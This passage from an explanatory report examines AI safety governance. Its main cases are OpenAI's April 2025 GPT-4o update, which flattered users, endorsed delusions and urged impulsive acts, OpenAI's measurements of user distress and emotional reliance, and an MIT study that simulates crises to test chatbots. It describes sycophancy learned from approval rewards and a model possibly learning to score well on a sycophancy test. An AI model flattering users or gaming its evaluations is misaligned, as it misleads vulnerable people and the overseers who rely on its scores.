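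xAI signed that chapter, though not the ones on transparency and copyright. The chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, so the code leaves room for sexual deepfakes. But it concentrates on dangers that come with the most advanced capabilities, and a fairly small image model can undress a photo. A developer could plausibly work through the four named risks with care and never test a request for a bikini.

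EU lawmakers amended the Act in 2026, postponing the main high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and toys. The delay did not affect Grok, which was outside those duties, but it gives makers of hiring and credit software another 16 months before they must do the assessment described in Article 9.

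The amendments also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers apps made for this purpose and general tools whose providers have not taken reasonable measures to prevent such images. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule when it had yet to enforce its existing ones. It may not have needed one to act against X, but the DSA's duty to assess systemic risks applies only to very large services. The ban can also cover services outside that duty, such as a nudification app with 5,000 customers or Grok's own website.

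It will take time to settle what counts as a reasonable measure, and providers will probably have to show that they tested for the obvious requests. But the ban covers only one abuse, which is now widely known. A company could comply with it fully and still release a tool that copies a person's voice from a ten-second recording without considering how someone might use that voice to deceive people over the phone.

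## The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that could harm users who had asked for nothing improper, unlike those who knowingly asked Grok to undress strangers. OpenAI withdrew the version within days and explained in unusual detail how it had passed the company's review.

### Five days in April

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, and about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI began releasing an update to the model on 24 April and finished the next day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality.

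Users soon complained that ChatGPT was praising everything, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. One user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. The critics included Emmett Shear, who had run OpenAI for 72 hours, according to VentureBeat's *Ex-OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy and flattery*.

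The new version also endorsed harmful and delusional statements, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

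In its first, short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much attention to "short-term feedback". Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, describes the training and the review step by step.

### How a thumbs-up can reward agreement

OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals reflect, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI has to decide how much weight to give each signal.

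The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including ones meant to make better use of users' feedback, ChatGPT's memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

A simplified example shows how this could happen. Suppose the total reward is

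R = (1 − w) × m + w × a

where m is the main score, a is the share of users who would give a thumbs-up, and w is the weight on their approval. Someone asks about putting their savings into a friend's restaurant. A candid answer gets a main score of 0.8, but only half of users like it. A flattering answer gets 0.6, and 90 per cent like it. If w is 0.1, the candid answer wins by 0.77 to 0.63. If w is 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. The order changes when w passes one third, although the main signal still prefers the candid answer and nobody has decided to build a flatterer.

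A thumbs-down is useful when the user can see the mistake, such as flour missing from a recipe. But users rate business advice about a restaurant long before they know whether the restaurant will fail.

OpenAI said that ChatGPT's memory, which lets it draw on earlier conversations, had increased the effects of sycophancy in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. A model with a record of what a user hopes for can presumably flatter that user more precisely, but OpenAI published no figures on this.

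The two accounts also leave unclear how new the use of thumbs ratings was. In the first, OpenAI described them as an ordinary part of training, while in the second it described an additional reward based on them. Willison (2025), a developer commenting on OpenAI's post in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that the company seemed to be using the ratings this way for the first time after collecting them for years. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company called it an early assessment and published no experiment in which it removed the changes one at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

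### What each stage of the review measured

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared prompts, covered maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, but a model can become more flattering without getting worse at maths. None of the tests specifically tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, discouraged it.

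The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide and health. A user who wants encouragement to invest in a restaurant falls outside both categories. The company had tests for false statements and deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop a release. It reserved red teaming for its most advanced models and risky new products, and it expected this update to be fairly subtle.

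Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Some said the model "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some testers were more worried about the change in tone and style.

Employees gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries a different account. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the model went too far in keeping conversations going and validating users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss this sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI's testers had identified the hazard by name before the launch, and the main failure was the decision to go ahead.

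OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users to compare it with the old one. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which answers users preferred when shown two side by side, and patterns of use. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

OpenAI then had to decide whether a few testers' unease outweighed the good results from its other tests. It launched the update because the users who tried it had liked it, and later described this as "the wrong call". A company can't cancel every release that makes a tester uneasy, but hands-on testing was the only stage likely to detect flattery. The good results from the other stages were therefore no evidence against the testers' concerns.

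The A/B test was an especially poor check because it shared a bias with the training. In April, users' approval helped to train the model and then helped to select it for release, so if people like flattery, a flattering model will do well at both stages. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares A/B testing to a step of reinforcement learning, because a company keeps an update if it improves the chosen measure and discards it otherwise.

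### Why a larger trial would not have helped

Developers cannot use immediate approval to detect a harm that users enjoy at the time. If OpenAI had included 100 times as many people in the trial, it would have measured how much they liked the new version about ten times more precisely, but it would not have learned any more about whether the version was good for them.

The objections users raised within two days don't necessarily contradict this, because someone who believes the praise has no reason to complain. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who could see each other's absurd examples online, and the flattery was crude enough to be embarrassing.

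An earlier warning had come in March, when Altman and other leaders received emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into the emails, which would have seemed very positive if treated as customer feedback.

Milder flattery continued after OpenAI rolled back the update. The restored version dated from late March and was also among "the last couple of" updates that Altman had called too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept it because it did not want to lose gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI did not release a less validating default model, GPT-5, until August, and some users then complained that it was cold.

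A better test would not depend on whether the user is pleased. For example, testers could give a model the same business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a rival's, and check whether its assessment changes. They could also ask users about the advice again three months later, though this would be slow and many would not reply.

### Whether sycophancy can now block a launch

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as reasons to block a launch. It said this would apply even if the evidence came from indirect measures or testers' impressions and the A/B results were good. It also promised to:

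- add sycophancy tests to its launch review
- sometimes let volunteers try a model and comment before release
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- improve its offline evaluations, its A/B tests and its checks against the Model Spec
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations

OpenAI's central promise was right because it addressed the decision as well as the missing test. But OpenAI did not say how much sycophancy would be too much or who could stop a release. Experts told Fortune (2025) that there was no easy fix, and that fully addressing the problem would take bigger changes in how companies develop and train models.

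OpenAI did publish sycophancy results for its next major model. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report issued with the model, lists a score of 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model on an offline test, against 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early trials, sycophantic replies were 69 per cent less common among free users and 75 per cent less common among paying users.

This is good evidence of improvement, but OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so GPT-5 may partly have learned to score well rather than to flatter less. The figures from live use help to check this, but OpenAI gave only the relative drop, so readers can't tell how many flattering replies remained.

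Sycophancy results for ChatGPT's default models in 2026 are harder to find. Neither OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), from May, nor OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the models that replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in August, lists a sycophancy test. Both include tests of emotional reliance and mental health, as does OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September. These tests cover some of the worst effects of flattery, but a chatbot that encourages someone to see more of their friends could still tell them that a terrible business plan is brilliant. OpenAI may well test for sycophancy internally, but outsiders can't check the results from the May and August cards.

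*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a broader test suite that does cover personality and tone. It uses 596 prompts to measure how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec. GPT-4o complied 72 per cent of the time, GPT-5.3 Instant 84 per cent and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 per cent. But the prompts cover 225 topics, with fewer than three prompts per topic on average, and Guo and Wolfe give no separate figure for sycophancy. They also call the suite a low-resolution view and warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously.

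OpenAI already has a method that might work better. For its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company took recent ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and used software to label the results for unsafe or deceptive content. It could label flattery the same way, before any user sees the new model and without relying on whether people liked the replies. But the method would miss flattery that builds up over a conversation, because the new model writes only the last reply.

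The August release tested the promise to block launches more directly. In deliberately difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, GPT-5.6 Sol broke OpenAI's policy in 9.9 per cent of replies, compared with 3.3 per cent for the previous default model, a statistically significant increase. OpenAI released the model anyway because it had seen no increase in undesirable replies in trials with real users, and said it would investigate the difference.

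This decision was more defensible than the one in April 2025 because the trials measured bad replies as well as user satisfaction. But conversations about self-harm make up a small share of all use, so a trial has to be very large to detect a change in how often the model handles them badly. OpenAI did not say how large its trials were. It again gave favourable evidence from live use more weight than a warning from another part of its review.

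Developers also need to measure whether a model is too discouraging, because one that finds fault with every plan would pass a test for flattery and still be a bad adviser. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, meaning discouraging, dismissive or moralising ones.

Commercial pressure makes the promise harder to keep. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. Even if nobody mentions flattery, managers with that goal have a reason to prefer the more flattering of two models.

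### Foreseeable harm, unknown scale

OpenAI had plenty of warning about this kind of harm. A researcher had described the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021, and Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI's own staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while" before the update. The company was also researching emotional reliance and had run a month-long study of how ChatGPT affected users' emotional well-being, but its launch review did not include this work.

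Some OpenAI staff had worried about related harms earlier. In 2020, the company's technology powered Replika, a chatbot companion app, and some users became dependent on their companions. Speaking about the risks of training chatbots to keep people coming back, Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, said some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Her remark makes it hard to call the basic hazard a surprise, though it isn't evidence that anyone predicted the April update.

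OpenAI has a better case that it could not have predicted the scale. The company expected a subtle update, but several changes that looked good separately seem to have had a much larger effect together. It also said that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. Nobody has published a reliable count of the people the update harmed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, but the April version was available for only about five days, so most of those cases can't simply be attributed to it.

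Uncertainty about the scale of the harm does not excuse OpenAI's failure to test for sycophancy. With 500 million weekly users, a harm that affected only one in 100,000 would reach 5,000 people a week, and a test would have taken very little work by comparison. OpenAI also knew little about the scale partly because its investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and had not yet begun to search for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

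## OpenAI's measurements of distress and emotional reliance

OpenAI's first study of how ChatGPT affected users' emotional well-being grew out of advanced voice mode, a feature the company demonstrated in May 2024 in which ChatGPT sighed, paused for breath and flirted. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that early outside testers told the chatbot "I'll miss you" when the testing ended. OpenAI's safety researchers then joined a team at the MIT Media Lab to study attachment to ChatGPT by analysing how people already used it and running a month-long trial.

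### What OpenAI could see in its own data

In the first study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used 25 automated classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional content. Each classifier prompted a language model with one question, such as whether ChatGPT had called the user by a pet name. No person read the conversations. The researchers compared a random sample of people who used advanced voice mode with "power users", who had been among the mode's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day.

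Even most power users rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, but a few triggered them in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users would hide these people, so a developer looking for emotional reliance has to examine the users who trigger the classifiers most often.

The researchers also surveyed 4,076 users. Only a minority considered ChatGPT a friend, and those who did tended to have more emotional conversations according to the classifiers, which is some evidence that the classifiers were measuring something real. However, the survey was voluntary and appeared only on ChatGPT's website, while voice mode was at first available only on phones.

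Neither the survey nor the classifiers could show whether ChatGPT made people attached to it or attracted people who were already lonely. Some power users' conversations became more emotional over time and others' less so, but OpenAI did not know what else was happening in their lives.

### What the trial randomised and what it did not

The trial was meant to help with this problem. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 981 people who completed the trial, out of 2,539 recruited. Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days and received $100 for finishing.

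The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal questions, impersonal questions or whatever they liked. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and "problematic use", meaning compulsive use with bad consequences.

After adjusting for time spent, people who used either of the two voices were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who used text. The regression coefficients were only 0.03 to 0.04 for loneliness and 0.07 to 0.11 for dependence. People who had personal conversations were slightly lonelier but less dependent than people who chose their topics freely.

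These comparisons are less reliable than would be expected from random assignment, because the researchers adjusted for time spent with ChatGPT, which the assigned mode had affected. People with the engaging voice spent 6.2 minutes a day with it, and people with text spent 4.4. More than 60 per cent of recruits also failed to complete the trial. Each of the nine groups had at least 99 people at the end, which makes it less likely that one version caused many more people to drop out than the others.

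In the best-known result, people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it, with more problematic use. But participants chose how long to use it beyond the five minutes, so heavy use was not randomised.

Heavy use can be linked to loneliness even if the chatbot has no effect or helps a little. Suppose a participant's relationship ends in the second week, and she sees fewer people, feels lonelier and talks to ChatGPT for longer in the evenings. Fang and colleagues controlled for how lonely participants were at the start, but that does not account for later events like this one. The correlation between time spent and the change in socialising was also modest, at −0.217, so time accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation (0.217² ≈ 0.047).

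The trial had no group without a chatbot. On average, participants became slightly less lonely but socialised less, and the researchers note that holidays or the season could explain both changes. Even the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to ChatGPT for three hours every night.

The researchers suggested reminding people to take a break during very long sessions. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, some OpenAI employees thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the company did not act on the idea for months. The critics were right that the trial didn't establish that heavy use causes harm. But a reminder is easy to add and remove, so OpenAI did not need that proof before trying one. It could have asked for volunteers, shown reminders to a random half, and compared how the two groups were doing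 a month later.

### Five steps and a set of written guides

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken in long conversations. The chatbot might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first, then give a harmful answer many messages later. OpenAI also admitted that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was.

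In October the company described how it was trying to improve. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), its staff follow five steps:

1. They define the problem by mapping the types of potential harm.
2. They begin to measure it with tests, data from real conversations and research on users.
3. They ask outside experts in mental health and safety to review the definitions and policies.
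4. They reduce the risk by training the model and changing the product.
5. They measure again and make further changes where necessary.

These five steps resemble the ISO/IEC guide's, except that they don't include deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A team could repeat them for years and improve its results each time without ever deciding how many bad replies are too many.

In the first step, OpenAI writes what it calls taxonomies, which are detailed guides to the signs of a sensitive conversation and to what good and bad replies look like. The taxonomy on emotional reliance separates healthy use from signs of exclusive attachment. Enjoying talking through the day with ChatGPT would presumably count as healthy use, while canceling plans with friends to do it would not. Other guidance covers psychosis and mania, and suicide and self-harm.

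### From small percentages to numbers of people

OpenAI used the taxonomies to estimate the prevalence of each problem, which is the share of users or messages in which it appears. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, and more than 900 million by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). The last column below assumes that the shares had not changed by February 2026.

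| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People, at 800 million users | People, at 900 million users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 | 630,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |

The rows can't be added together, because one person can show several signs. For suicide, the share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

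The estimates are for a single week. The total for a year would be between 1.2 million, if the same people expressed suicidal intent every week, and about 62 million, if they were different people each week. A developer planning help for these users would want to know whether they are a stable group in long-term trouble or a much larger group in brief crises.

Most of these people may have been in distress before they opened ChatGPT. According to a figure cited by Platformer, 12.6 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. The first two rows therefore measure how many vulnerable people use ChatGPT, which is useful for deciding how much care to take but does not show how many it harmed. Attachment to ChatGPT, by contrast, could not exist without the product, but the estimate does not show how many of the 1.2 million people were worse off.

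### Why a very accurate detector is usually wrong

All these estimates depend on software that looks for rare conditions, so false alarms can outnumber real cases, as they did with the would-be poisoners. Suppose 1 person in 10,000 is at risk, and a detector is right 99 per cent of the time both for people at risk and for everyone else. Among a million people:

- 100 are at risk, and the detector flags 99 of them.
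- 999,900 are not at risk, and the detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of them, or 9,999.

It flags 10,098 people in total, of whom 99 are at risk. That is just under 1 per cent. In general, the share of flagged people who are really at risk is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

where p is the true prevalence, s is the share of at-risk people whom the detector catches, and f is the share of other people whom it wrongly flags. With a prevalence of 0.15 per cent, OpenAI's figure for suicidal planning or intent, the same detector would be right about 13 per cent of the time.

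OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote and compares it to testing for a rare disease. To catch a useful share of unsafe conversations, it has to tolerate some false alarms. But it did not publish the error rates behind its estimates, and small changes in those rates greatly change the estimates.

If a detector catches 80 per cent of people with suicidal intent and flags 0.15 per cent of all users, the true prevalence depends on how often it raises false alarms. With no false alarms, the prevalence is about 0.19 per cent, or 1.5 million people out of 800 million. If the detector wrongly flags one in every 1,000 people without suicidal intent, the prevalence is about 0.06 per cent, or 500,000 people. "More than a million people a week" is therefore less certain than it sounds, and OpenAI was right to call its figures initial estimates that might change materially.

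The harm from a false alarm depends on the response it triggers. Showing a helpline to somebody who doesn't need it takes a few seconds of their time. Telling their sister that they may be suicidal could damage a relationship or stop them from confiding in anyone. OpenAI's *ChatGPTの「信頼できる連絡先」機能を発表* (2026), the Japanese announcement of a "trusted contact" feature, explains that an adult can name one person to alert in a serious crisis and that, as an added check, trained reviewers assess the case as well as automated systems.

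In the invented population of a million, reviewers who were right 95 per cent of the time would pass on about 94 of the 99 real cases and 500 of the 9,999 false ones. Roughly one alert in six would then be correct, compared with one in 100 before. But the reviewers would have to read the private messages of more than 10,000 people. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny OpenAI team that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to review.

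### Three measures of the same improvement

OpenAI updated the default version of GPT-5 on 3 October 2025 and later reported the effects. In an automated test of difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and delusions, the share of replies that complied with OpenAI's taxonomy rose from 27 to 92 per cent. Mental health experts found 39 per cent fewer undesired replies on the same topics. OpenAI estimated that such replies fell by 65 per cent in real conversations.

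The 92 per cent figure is a level of compliance, whereas the 39 per cent figure is a relative fall in bad replies. Converting the automated results into falls makes them easier to compare with the others. A rise in compliance from 27 to 92 per cent means that failures fell from 73 to 8 per cent, a relative drop of 89 per cent.

| Area | Failures in the automated test | Fall in automated test | Fall in real conversations | Fall according to experts |
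|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 3% | 94% | about 80% | 42% |

The experts' results are still much less impressive, especially in the first and last rows. One difference is that the experts compared the October version with GPT-4o, an older model known for its flattery, while the automated test and the estimates from real conversations compared it with the GPT-5 of 15 August.

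But comparing the update with GPT-4o should have made the experts' figures larger. OpenAI had said in August that GPT-5 already gave over 25 per cent fewer poor replies in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. If the October update then removed 65 per cent of the remaining poor replies, the total fall since GPT-4o should have been about 74 per cent (1 − 0.75 × 0.35), nearly twice what the experts found. This calculation is rough because each measurement used different conversations, but the choice of older model doesn't explain the gap.

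The choice of test cases probably explains part of why the improvement was larger in the automated tests than in ordinary use. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built the tests around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal replies. Better replies in those cases would improve the test results more than they would improve the models' replies as a whole. OpenAI says the error rates in these tests do not represent ordinary use.

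The marking also differed, with language models applying OpenAI's policies in the automated tests and psychiatrists and psychologists judging the replies in the experts' review. The gap between the two sets of results is smallest for suicide and self-harm, which OpenAI had been training its models to handle since early 2023, and largest in the two areas for which the company had just created new tests. A model that has recently learned a new set of rules will do particularly well when it is marked against those rules.

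The experts' finding is the most informative of the three about whether replies improved in a way clinicians would recognise. The experts judged more than 1,800 replies, but OpenAI gave only the relative fall in undesired ones, as it did with sycophancy, so readers can't tell how many were undesired.

### When clinicians disagree

The experts agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable 71 to 77 per cent of the time, but two people judging at random would also agree quite often. If each expert called half of the replies undesirable, chance alone would produce 50 per cent agreement, and the experts would score between 0.42 and 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each called only a fifth undesirable, chance alone would produce 68 per cent agreement, and they would score between 0.09 and 0.28. OpenAI describes the reliability as "fair", which seems about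 right or slightly generous.

Some of this disagreement is reasonable. If a frightened man believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts, one psychiatrist might want ChatGPT to contradict the belief at once, while another might worry that he would then stop talking. A developer still has to choose one answer to train the model on, and it marks the model against that answer. A score of 97 per cent for emotional reliance therefore means that the model nearly always did what OpenAI had decided it should do. Clinicians agree with one another less often than that, so the score can't be read as the share of replies they would approve of.

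OpenAI wrote the rules, trained the model to follow them and had other models check whether it did. If a rule is wrong, the training and the checks can both repeat the mistake, and the score will still rise. OpenAI's own example of a good reply shows how this can happen. A user says they like talking to AI more than to real people. ChatGPT answers warmly that it is there to add to what people give, not replace it, and asks what makes conversations with it feel "easier or better than talking to people". Platformer pointed out that the question invites the user to keep chatting and to compliment ChatGPT. The reply evidently satisfied OpenAI's taxonomy, but someone trying to discourage dependence would probably have left out that question.

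Outsiders can't look for more such problems because OpenAI has published little about what the tests contain. Willison (2025) complained that the system card for the next model, GPT-5.1, had "vanishingly little detail" beyond names such as "mental health" and "emotional reliance". The card does show that OpenAI had made both tests a standard part of its review before release, an improvement on a launch review that didn't cover emotional reliance.

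Two kinds of evidence help to check the rules themselves. OpenAI has used AI judges to search conversations for replies that seemed to affect users badly, including in areas where its written rules are less specific. This could find gaps in a taxonomy, although an AI judge's rating is only an estimate of the effect on the user. The MIT lab tested the new GPT-5 with simulated mental health crises. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the lab found a significant improvement, but that the model still did poorly when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. The model's score of 97 per cent on OpenAI's automated test of emotional reliance had barely reflected that weakness.

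### Notes that carry a warning into the next conversation

Every test so far looked at one conversation at a time. But a question about the maximum dose of a painkiller means something different if the person wrote in a separate chat three days earlier that they wanted to die. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was working on this problem, and its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published in May, describes its solution.

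When earlier conversations contain signs of serious danger, a model trained for safety reasoning writes short, factual notes about them, which OpenAI calls safety summaries. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In the painkiller example, ChatGPT could use the note about the earlier message to leave out the dose, ask whether the person was safe and suggest someone to call. The father with the open packet would still get a useful answer because he has no such note. The summaries partly solve the problem of judging a request without knowing who is asking.

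OpenAI tested the changes on conversations designed to imitate high-risk situations. With GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model at the time, the rate of safe replies across several conversations rose by 39 per cent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 per cent for harm to others. Related training raised the rate within one long conversation by 50 and 16 per cent respectively. OpenAI again did not report the starting rates.

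The company also had more than 4,000 evaluations of the notes. The notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. If about two-thirds of them scored 4 for accuracy and the rest scored 5, most would contain only a small error. But the average would be about the same if every note scored either 5 or 1, and then about one in six would be badly wrong. If a novelist asked about a poisoning in her book and the note said she was planning one, she might get guarded answers for weeks without knowing why.

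Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the notes. This is reassuring about everyday use, but OpenAI did not say how often it writes notes about people who are not in danger. The base-rate problem applies here too, and a false alarm can now affect later chats as well as the one in which it occurred. The notes also create a privacy risk, as does any record of who is in distress.

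Safety summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not emotional reliance, which is the harm most likely to develop across many conversations. A lonely teenager who comes to rely on a homework assistant may never write anything that would trigger a summary.

### Later figures on teenagers

In October 2026 OpenAI published its first report on how teenagers use ChatGPT. They use it for less than 15 minutes a day on average, and fewer than 2 per cent chat for more than three hours without stopping, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The 2 per cent figure is more informative than the average, because the 2025 studies had already shown that emotional use is concentrated among a small group. For every million teenage users, it allows for up to 20,000 with sessions of more than three hours.

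By then OpenAI had break reminders, which its researchers had suggested after the MIT trial. Nearly half of the teenagers who saw one paused or ended the chat within five minutes, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. OpenAI presented this as a sign that its measures were working, but many chats would have ended in those five minutes anyway, and we can't know how many without a comparison group. The company could still run that comparison, and the results would be much easier to interpret than those of the original trial.

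The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, an outside test published the same day, examined whether OpenAI's systems detect when teenagers are in danger. Testers from the American nonprofit Common Sense Media tried more than 4,000 prompts. They also used more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent's account, to discuss suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. No parent received an alert.

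OpenAI replied that alerts can take several hours to start working after a parent links an account, so most of the tests may have finished too early. Common Sense Media said that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations produced an alert. A dozen accounts are too few to estimate how often the system misses a real crisis, but the test checked for missed cases, which OpenAI's prevalence figures can't measure. Even if OpenAI is right about the delay, a parent who links an account after seeing something frightening will probably expect alerts to work the same night.

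OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). New prevalence figures would be valuable, but the company has warned that they may not be comparable with the old ones because its taxonomies and methods keep changing. If OpenAI scored one sample of conversations under both the 2025 and 2027 definitions, readers could tell whether any fall in the figures reflected less distress or only a change in what was counted.

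## Simulated crises as a test before release

OpenAI measured distress among people who were already using ChatGPT. A developer can look for dangerous replies before release, without exposing anyone to them, by using software to simulate a person in crisis. The MIT Media Lab, which had worked with OpenAI on the month-long trial, published a detailed test of this kind in November 2025. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) turned 18 reported cases of harm into 2,160 scenarios and tried them on four language models.

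### From 18 cases to 8,640 conversations

The researchers chose three cases for each of six conditions: addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. GPT-5 summarised each case as an action by the chatbot and an outcome for the user. In one addiction case, a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment believed that a Meta chatbot was a real woman and died after a fall on his way to meet her. The chatbot's action was simulating an intimate relationship without correcting his belief.

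GPT-5 then wrote new scenarios for each case that kept the action but changed the person. It wrote five for each of 24 groups of users (four ages, two genders and three income levels), making 120 scenarios per case.

The researchers then applied clinical staging, which divides the course of a condition into stages from early signs to its most severe form. They took the stages from published models, with three for suicide, five for homicide and four for each of the others. For each scenario, GPT-5 wrote one or two ordinary opening messages and then three to five messages per stage. One invented child, Mia, starts by telling the chatbot about her puppy. At the first stage of addiction she calls the chatbot her secret best friend, at the third she is late for ballet because she prefers talking to it, and at the fourth she panics when it is unavailable.

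The researchers sent these messages to GPT-5, Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Sao10K Euryale, a model popular for role play and companionship. Each model received the conversation so far but no system prompt. GPT-5-mini then judged whether each reply improved the user's situation, worsened it or did neither. It received the scenario, including the expected outcome, but not the earlier messages, so that a model's previous replies would not influence the judgement.

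GPT-5-mini classified 139,808 replies, excluding the opening messages. It rated 53 per cent as improving the situation, 10 per cent as neutral and 37 per cent, or 51,693, as making it worse. On average, GPT-5 improved the situation in 86.7 per cent of its replies, Gemma in 57.2, Llama in 43.8 and Euryale in 25.8. The overall 37 per cent therefore depends heavily on which four models the researchers picked, so it isn't a rate for chatbots in general.

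In the homicide and addiction scenarios, 54.7 per cent of non-neutral replies made matters worse, compared with 34.1 per cent for suicide and 23.3 per cent for depression. The user's age, gender and income together explained only about 3 per cent of the variation.

### Four mechanisms and fifteen failure modes

The researchers used software to group the 51,693 harmful replies by similarity, and GPT-5-mini wrote labels for the groups.

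| Mechanism | Replies | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional minimisation | 18,150 | Minimising distress (11,430); minimising distress by calling odd experiences coincidences (6,720) |
| Maladaptive support | 15,396 | Superficial engagement (2,420); minimising distress by calling it normal (2,327); encouraging risky actions (2,128); normalising escapism (2,105); validation without guidance (2,104); romanticising loss and attachment (1,725); reinforcing paranoia (1,346); inadequate crisis response (810); normalising finality (431) |
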